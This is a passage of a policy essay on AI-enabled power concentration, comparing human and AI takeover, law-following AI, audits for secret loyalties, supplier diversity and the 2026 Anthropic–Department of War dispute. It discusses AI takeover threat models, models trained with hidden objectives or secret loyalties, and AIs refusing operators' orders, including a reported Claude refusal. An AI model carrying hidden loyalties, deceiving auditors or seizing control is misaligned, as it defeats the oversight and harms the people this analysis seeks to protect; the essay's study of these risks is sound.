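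Good design would make a project less dangerous. Forethought's 2026 note favours a coalition of democratic governments with fixed voting shares, so that no single government could easily take over. The members would agree to renegotiate its terms after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat once did. The note prefers this to a global democracy, partly on the expectation that the United States would refuse to give up so much power. It also argues that moving from one person in charge to 100 million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

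That may be a sensible way to estimate how many different values will influence the future, but it is a poor measure of justice. If the coalition represented 800 million people, nine in ten people would have no vote in it, and each would have as little say as under a dictator. The promise to renegotiate would also mean little if by then the project could ignore anyone who wanted changes.

### AI that always obeys

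Alignment, in the sense of AI reliably doing what its operators intend, protects people from an AI takeover, but it also gives the operators a workforce that never refuses an order. Better alignment therefore gives the operators more power, which can make a human takeover easier.

The danger from misaligned AI should shrink once engineers learn how to align it, but the danger from obedient AI lasts as long as the AI does, because good operators can change their minds or lose their positions to worse ones. If each of twenty successive groups of operators had an independent 5% chance of seriously abusing its power, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

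A law could limit who may use obedient AI systems and for what, but the systems would still obey a president who broke that law. Developers could instead build AI that serves no particular person and refuses to help anyone seize power, much as a constitutional court is supposed to serve the constitution rather than the government of the day. However, AI with firm commitments of its own is harder to correct if those commitments are mistaken.

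Careful design can reduce this conflict. AI could refuse to take part in a coup and still let people shut it down, since refusing an order does not require resisting the person who gave it. The refusal would be useless if one person could retrain the AI to obey, so several independent bodies would have to approve any change to its instructions.

Alignment research can increase the danger of human takeover and still be worth doing. Suppose, as nonplus estimates, that aligned superintelligence would have a 23% chance of leaving fewer than 25 people in control, and that misaligned superintelligence would have a 50% chance of taking over. The table shows what happens if research raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%.

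| Outcome, given superintelligence | 50% chance of alignment | 80% chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A few people take control | 11.5% | 18.4% |
| AI takes control | 25% | 10% |
| Either | 36.5% | 28.4% |

The research raises the risk of human takeover by 6.9 percentage points and lowers the risk of AI takeover by 15. On these figures, it makes things worse overall only if human takeover is more than about 2.2 times as bad as AI takeover.

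### Human takeover and AI takeover compared

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse, contrary to what many people assume. He observes that current AI systems seem kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and thinks their training explains this. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely than a society can monitor a person.

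But the AI systems and people who would seize power are not typical. If an AI took over, its developers' attempts to align it must have failed at least in part, which is evidence that its values are worse. Davidson thinks the developers might still have given the AI good aims and failed only to make it unwilling to pursue them by force. People who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. They might also act out of sadism or revenge, which he considers less likely in AI.

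Davidson also gives reasons to fear AI takeover more than human takeover. Almost everyone values things like friendship, love and games, so even a bad human ruler would probably preserve some of them. AI systems could have a much wider range of values, including some that people would find worthless. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting work done, and so might fill the future with efficient activity that does nobody any good. A human ruler could also avoid many blunders by taking advice from AI, so the greater competence Davidson expects of AI may be only a weak reason to prefer AI takeover.

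Davidson's conclusion is tentative, and the behaviour of current systems supports it only weakly, because they act under human supervision and have little power, and training can reward a system for seeming good as well as for being good. He does not come close to showing that human takeover would be 2.2 times as bad. The calculation therefore still favours alignment research, though it also shows why someone has to work on the question of whom aligned AI will obey.

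The two sides of the priorities dispute may also rank AI takeover and human takeover differently. Someone who worries only about extinction will probably fear AI takeover more, because a human ruler has more reason to keep human beings alive. Someone who agrees with Kolodny will see an additional wrong in human takeover, because it would make people inferior to another person, whereas people ruled by AI would be powerless without being anyone's inferiors.

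### Models that only some people may use

In 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own, too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Competitors' models will probably match these abilities before long, and eventually so will models that anyone can download.

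Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start. Suppose a bank needs six months to repair its software, and attackers will have equally good AI in nine months. If the bank gets access now, it finishes three months before the attackers are ready. If the developer releases the model to everyone today, the attackers can exploit the bank's flaws for up to six months while it repairs them. A hospital that has to wait nine months, until the attackers also have access, will be just as exposed then as the bank would be under an open release today. So restriction mostly helps the organizations that the developer chooses, and anyone who uses their products.

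The developer gains most, because it can use the full model and decide who else can. A government that needs an American company's permission to protect its networks has lost some of its independence. The same capabilities could also help plotters disable a country's military or communications systems, so exclusive access affects the risk of a coup. Anthropic may use its position responsibly, but on Pettit's view the hospital would still not be secure, because its protection would depend on the company's goodwill.

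Better terms of access could keep the head start while limiting this power. The developer could publish its criteria for choosing partners and let an outside body hear appeals from those it turns down. Partners could be required to share their repairs with hospitals and other organizations that never use the model. The restriction could end on a fixed date unless an independent body renewed it. An outside inspector could examine records of how the developer's own staff use the model, since rules that bind only customers leave the developer, the most powerful user, unchecked. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the strongest capabilities widely when that is safe, and with several trusted actors, such as Congress and auditors, when it isn't.

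Wider access makes theft of the model more likely. If each organization with a copy has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with ten organizations and about 39% with fifty. The developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting others use it remotely. But the developer could then cut them off, so they would need a contract that forbids this without good cause.

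### Open release and slowdowns

Publishing a model for anyone to run takes away the developer's power to choose who uses it. It also lets people remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. If Anthropic had published Mythos, the hospital would have received it on the same day as the attackers. For a capability that lets one person cause enormous harm, open release comes close to Bostrom's black ball. For most other capabilities, open release spreads power at little risk, and some dangerous ones may become safe to publish once defenders have made repairs. A developer could commit in advance to publishing a restricted model after a set period, although by then it might have a better model that nobody else could use.

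Critics argue that an industry-wide slowdown would protect the companies already in the lead. The effect depends largely on where governments set the limit on training computation. Suppose the leading company has trained a model with 100 units of computation, and a challenger has trained one with 40. If governments ban training runs above 100 units, the challenger can catch up while the leader waits. If they ban runs above 50, the challenger has to stop at half the leader's computation, and the leader keeps a model that nobody else is allowed to match.

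MAGIC's rules could have that second effect. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations for each training run, a hundredth of the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their models. They would also lower the limit over time as algorithms became more efficient. If companies could keep using models they had trained before the ban, the law would protect their lead.

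A slowdown can help the leading companies in other ways. Large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and safety tests needed to comply with new rules. If the leading companies agreed among themselves on how fast to develop AI, they would be acting much like a cartel, which limits what its members produce. But a measure that benefits these companies may still be necessary, so their interest in it does not refute the case for slowing down.

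Governments could reduce the benefit to incumbents by applying the limit to the use of existing models as well as to new training, and including models that companies use only internally. A public body could set the pace, and its powers could lapse unless the legislature renewed them. A slowdown on these terms could help with both safety and power concentration by giving researchers more time to solve alignment, giving courts and legislatures more time to adapt, and letting workers and officials keep their leverage for longer. It would work less well if one country slowed down while an autocratic rival did not.

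### When the conflict is real

Better design can remove the conflict when a safety measure works by keeping a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. Such a measure rarely has to exclude inspectors or give one person the final say. The bank can repair its software just as well if a court can examine how it used the model, and a training limit works just as well if voters can replace the people who enforce it.

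The two concerns conflict when protection requires someone to have power that nobody else can match or delay. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, police might have only minutes to stop each attempt, and a city could be destroyed while they waited for several independent bodies to agree. Courts could review the officers' decisions afterwards, but only if the officers could not use their surveillance powers to intimidate the judges. If no arrangement could prevent that intimidation, people would have to choose between a greater risk of destruction and a greater risk of tyranny. Someone who cares only about extinction and someone who cares most about justice could then reasonably choose differently.

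Nobody knows whether AI will create a danger that only a single controller could manage. A government or company that wants sole control for the sake of safety should therefore have to show that divided control would fail, because several independent bodies might be able to manage even a very grave danger together.

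## Measures that serve both justice and catastrophe prevention

Both sides of the priorities dispute have reason to support a measure against concentrated power if it passes three tests:

- It reduces a wrong that people suffer now.
- It lowers the chance that a small group gains entrenched control.
- It does not hand the same power to someone else.

People easily overlook the last of the three tests. A government that nationalizes a dominant AI company ends the company's unchecked power, but the public is no safer if one minister then controls the models. Whether a measure passes all three tests usually depends on how it is designed.

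### Limits on surveillance and automated force

A legislature can forbid the police to use facial recognition on crowds, or require a judge's permission for each search. It can also require human officers to make arrests and decide when to use force. These laws protect people the authorities watch today. They also preserve public protest and officers' ability to refuse orders, which are both checks on anyone who tries to seize power later.

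Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require approval from several senior officers, possibly with judges able to veto them.

Beraja and colleagues' study of China is fairly good evidence that surveillance weakens protest. There is much less evidence that a legal ban restrains a government that wants to ignore it. In 2025, Hungary passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify attendees. Critics argued that this breached the European Union's AI Act. A very large crowd marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later said they would not fine the participants. The size of the crowd probably protected them more than the AI Act did.

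A leader who means to seize power can repeal or break such a law, but Forethought argues that many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, which a law can prevent. If a leader does break the law, everyone else is warned and officers have a legal reason to refuse orders. The protection is strongest where the authorities never build the system, because a city without a camera network cannot quickly start using one against its critics.

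Limits on surveillance give little power to anyone, because they mostly keep surveillance powers from being used. But if a law binds the police and exempts the security services, surveillance may move to the agencies the public can see least.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the people they work for and will break the law for them. They argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including criminal and constitutional law, whatever their users want. The law could place duties on the agents without giving them any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following matters most when AI does the work of government.

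Forethought recommends putting such rules in developers' published documents on how their models should behave, along with a rule against helping anyone insert a secret loyalty. Some developers have begun to do this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers models for general use, and Anthropic says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Armies and ministries, where the rule would matter most, are likely to use specialized models.

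Requiring AI to obey the law also has limits. A president and a court might give contradictory orders, each citing the constitution, and Forethought concedes that nobody has worked out how AI should interpret the law in such cases. Some steps towards a coup are legal, and others look innocent on their own. Finding flaws in military software, for example, is the first step both in repairing it and in attacking it. Developers could keep records of how people use their models and look for suspicious patterns later, but one bad response from an armed system might have caused a disaster by then.

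A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law, and law-following AI would then enforce whatever he enacted. This is a good reason for a separate rule against AI helping anyone entrench himself in power, such as the one in Anthropic's constitution. But someone has to decide which uses of power are illegitimate, and if the developer decides, it gains influence over every government that uses its models. The rule therefore avoids handing power to the developer only if courts or other independent bodies can settle disputed cases.

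Benefit claimants would gain something, though perhaps not much. An agency's AI could refuse an instruction to break discrimination law, but software can also discriminate without being instructed to.

### Audits for secret loyalties

An audit for secret loyalties investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether such audits can work. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

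This is encouraging, but it is a single case. A chief executive with much better AI than the auditors have could probably hide a loyalty more carefully. Forethought wants auditors to see the training code and its change history too, because inserting a loyalty may leave traces there. Companies will object that their secrets could leak. Forethought suggests that if they refuse to give outsiders full access, internal teams could do the deeper audits. That would help against a disloyal engineer, but much less against the chief executive, since the team works for him.

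Audits of this kind do little for people who already suffer injustice from AI systems, unless the auditors also look for discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they suggest that the two fields design evaluations together. Joint auditors would use the same access to check for both discrimination and catastrophic risks. Their audit would still not help the disability claimants if the agency's software did not come from a large developer.

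An auditor with full access could steal the model or sell a favourable report. Using several auditors, none of whom the company can choose or dismiss, would make this harder.

80,000 Hours considers these audits, and security against a company's own staff, among the more tractable measures. Neither stops a government from openly ordering AI that obeys its leader.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

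Developers can disclose what their best models can do, which rules they train them to follow and how they use their computing power. Public bodies can disclose which decisions they base on software and how people can challenge them, since someone who cannot find out why an agency refused her has little chance of proving it wrong. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that Dutch authorities used to flag possible benefit fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked.

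Employees often learn of wrongdoing before anyone else. Laws that protect those who report it help workers now and make it harder for a few executives to plan a seizure of power in secret. These laws no longer work once a leader has used loyal AI to replace the employees who could expose him, which is a reason to pass them early.

Disclosure restrains a company only if others act on it. Companies publish their lobbying spending, for example, but continue to lobby. A journalist or a rival company can use a disclosure to start a public argument, and a court can use it as evidence. Some details, such as exactly how a model attacks power stations, would also help criminals, so a developer should report those in confidence to a regulator. Because the regulator would then know things that the public does not, a legislature should be able to question it.

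### Several suppliers and public computing capacity

Forethought recommends that governments build military AI with systems from several independent developers. A secret loyalty in one company's models would then affect only part of the force. How much this helps depends on how much of the force a coup would require.

Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of hiding a secret loyalty in its systems. If one supplier provides the whole force, there is a 5% chance that all of it is disloyal. The table shows the chances if five suppliers each provide a fifth.

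| Share of the force that a coup requires | Disloyal suppliers needed | Chance that there are at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1 | 22.6% |
| Two fifths | 2 | 2.3% |
| Three fifths | 3 | 0.1% |

If a fifth of the force is enough for a coup, having five suppliers makes the risk much higher, because any one of them could carry it out. If a coup requires more than that, the disloyal suppliers would also have to cooperate, so the risk is even lower than the table suggests. Because a coup may need only a small force, a government that buys from several companies should also make sure that the rest of the force can stop any one supplier's part. The suppliers must also be truly independent. Forethought warns that if they all use the same developer's AI to build their systems, a single loyalty could spread to all of them.

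Public computing capacity lets people outside the AI companies run and study AI. A university could use a publicly owned data centre to test a hospital's software, for example, without asking the supplier for permission. The centre could be smaller than those of the largest companies, because examining a model takes far less computing than building the best one. An independent body should decide who may use the centre, because ministers could favour their supporters and shut out their critics.

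### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers between AI companies, stop cloud providers from favouring their own models and require them to let customers leave. These measures would help a hospital that now depends on one supplier, and would make it harder for one company to gain a large lead by buying its rivals.

Antitrust lawsuits can be slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. AI companies could change dramatically in that time. Merger control is faster, because the authorities can act before a deal goes through.

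More competition may also push developers to take more risks, and competition law may stop them from agreeing to be careful. A legislature could exempt safety agreements that a public body has approved and published. Without that oversight, companies might use safety as an excuse to divide up the market.

Competition law could help a head of government gain power. A president who controls the competition authority can threaten companies that defy him and leave the others alone. To avoid this, the authority has to be independent, and companies must be able to appeal to courts that he does not control.

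### Sharing the income from AI

Governments could tax the profits of AI companies or take a public stake in them, and pay the proceeds to everyone. This would help people who lose work or bargaining power to AI. It could also make them harder to intimidate, since people with income that doesn't depend on their jobs can afford to strike or be fired.

A public fund that owns shares in AI companies would have to pay out large sums to replace people's wages. Suppose AI companies earn $2 trillion a year in profit and the fund owns 10% of them. If it pays out its whole share in a country of 340 million people, each person gets about $590 a year.

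Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, which suggests that a dividend from AI wealth could also last. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the following year the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Most Alaskans have other income, but if people lived entirely on payments from AI, officials who could cut those payments at will would dominate them. Relying on a few AI companies for revenue could also cause the intelligence curse.

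A better design would give each person shares in their own name, with voting rights that officials could not cancel. If people could sell their shares, many would probably end up with the rich, so the law might have to forbid sales. Even then, the shares would not protect anyone from a government with machines that follow its orders.

### How the measures compare

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure.

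| Measure | Reduces a present wrong | Lowers the chance of entrenched control | Avoids handing over the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance and automated force | A lot | Somewhat | Yes, unless the security services are exempt |
| Law-following AI | A little | A lot, if it works | Only if developers do not have the last word |
| Audits for secret loyalties | A little, unless they cover bias | A lot against companies, little against governments | Yes, with several independent auditors |
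| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes |
| Several suppliers | A little | Somewhat, if none can act alone | Mostly |
| Public computing capacity | Somewhat | A little | Only if ministers do not control access |
| Competition law | Somewhat | A little | Only with an independent authority |
| Shared AI income | A lot | A little | Only if people own their shares |

Someone who puts present injustice first will probably start with shared income and limits on surveillance. Someone who mainly fears a permanent loss will start with law-following AI and audits for secret loyalties. Limits on surveillance and automated force are the best candidate for a shared campaign, and disclosure is nearly as good. Both sides can gain from either measure even if it is nobody's first choice, as in the earlier example of the three grants.

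The two sides may also disagree about how to begin. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, which suggests that extra effort could achieve a lot. But it warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Campaigners against police facial recognition would find that advice odd, since they have worked on part of the problem for years.

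### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the defence department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

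On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that, according to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, no American company had ever received. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation on 3 March was narrower and concerned procurement for national security systems.

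Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The department also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. One of its under secretaries said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the department had a serious complaint, since no commander should have to wait for a supplier's permission during a battle.

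In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. In the negotiations he had argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

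The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company a fair process and misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The court accepted that the department could choose any supplier. But it doubted that officials feared sabotage, partly because one of them had written to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

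On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might interfere with a system. The majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

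The California court had interpreted the same incidents differently. It found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found no dispute that Amodei had told the department the company did not object to the operation.

The first designation therefore remains blocked while the second stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will rehear the case, because it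 has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

### Who should limit the state's use of AI

Anthropic's two limits were a check on the government, but a company is an odd source for such a check. Nobody elected its executives, and Kolodny would object that they had far more say than ordinary citizens over what their country's army may do.

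The limits also applied to only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others to choose from, none of which had raised these concerns. Suppose five companies could provide AI for mass surveillance, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Having several suppliers protects the public from a company with a secret loyalty, but it also lets a government choose the most compliant one.

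Leaving the decision to the government has a worse flaw, because the government would be setting its own limits. An "all lawful uses" standard restricts the government less than it seems to, because the law has gaps. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, and AI could combine such records into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy that its leaders can rewrite.

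Congress is better placed than either to set limits, because a statute would bind every supplier as well as the department, and voters could replace the people who wrote it. Amodei made a similar case for limits set by Congress in a February 2026 interview, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). But Congress can take years to act, and the president's own party may control it. Until it does, a company's refusal is useful mainly because it starts a public argument. If Anthropic had quietly signed, few people would have heard that the department wanted the two limits removed.

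Punishing a company for refusing a government's terms matters more than denying it the contract. If a department just buys from another supplier, it keeps its authority and the company can stick to its principles. But if the government can also cut the company off from much of its other business, the next company may not dare to refuse. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the appeals court's reading could extend a power traditionally used against hostile suppliers to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

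The ruling could also affect law-following AI. According to Mondaq, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even though the company could not alter the model afterwards. Any model that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake. If the ruling stands, training a model to refuse unlawful orders may give the department grounds to exclude it.

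The department's worry about dependence is still reasonable. An army that cannot replace a supplier is in much the same position as the hospital that relies on one company's AI. But the department can protect itself without punishing a company for saying no. It can test each model before using it, as it already does, keep a second supplier ready, and insist on a long notice period.

### What current rules cover

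Recent American laws on the most advanced AI mainly address safety, or whether a system might cause a disaster, rather than who may control the system and what they may do with it.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects some employees who raise concerns about such risks, and it set up a consortium to plan a public computing centre, CalCompute. But it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A bloodless seizure of power could fall outside that definition. An engineer who discovered that her chief executive had trained a secret loyalty into a model might therefore need another law to protect her. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report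 an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans several uses of AI that could help concentrate power. It forbids social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, and building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. It also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Police may still search recorded footage under looser rules, so they might later identify a protester who passed a camera. None of the Act applies to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which includes many of the systems that would matter most in a coup.

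The Act also classifies software that decides claims for public benefits as high-risk, so agencies and their suppliers will have to test and document it and keep it under human oversight. These requirements would help the disability claimants more than any other part of the Act. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

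The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the president and leading technology companies had signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties if instructed to. But President Trump said he would name the person who oversees the accord, so it offers little protection against a president who works with a company to gain power.

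| Rule | Mainly about | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: prohibitions | Power | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: duties for benefit software | Present wrongs | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| White House accord | Safety | Signed, but not legally enforceable |

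None of these rules would have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. The two state laws govern developers rather than the military, the European Act exempts military use, and the accord covers the companies' own controls. If Congress wrote the two disputed limits into law, the department could not avoid them by changing suppliers, and no company would have to decide alone whether to enforce them.
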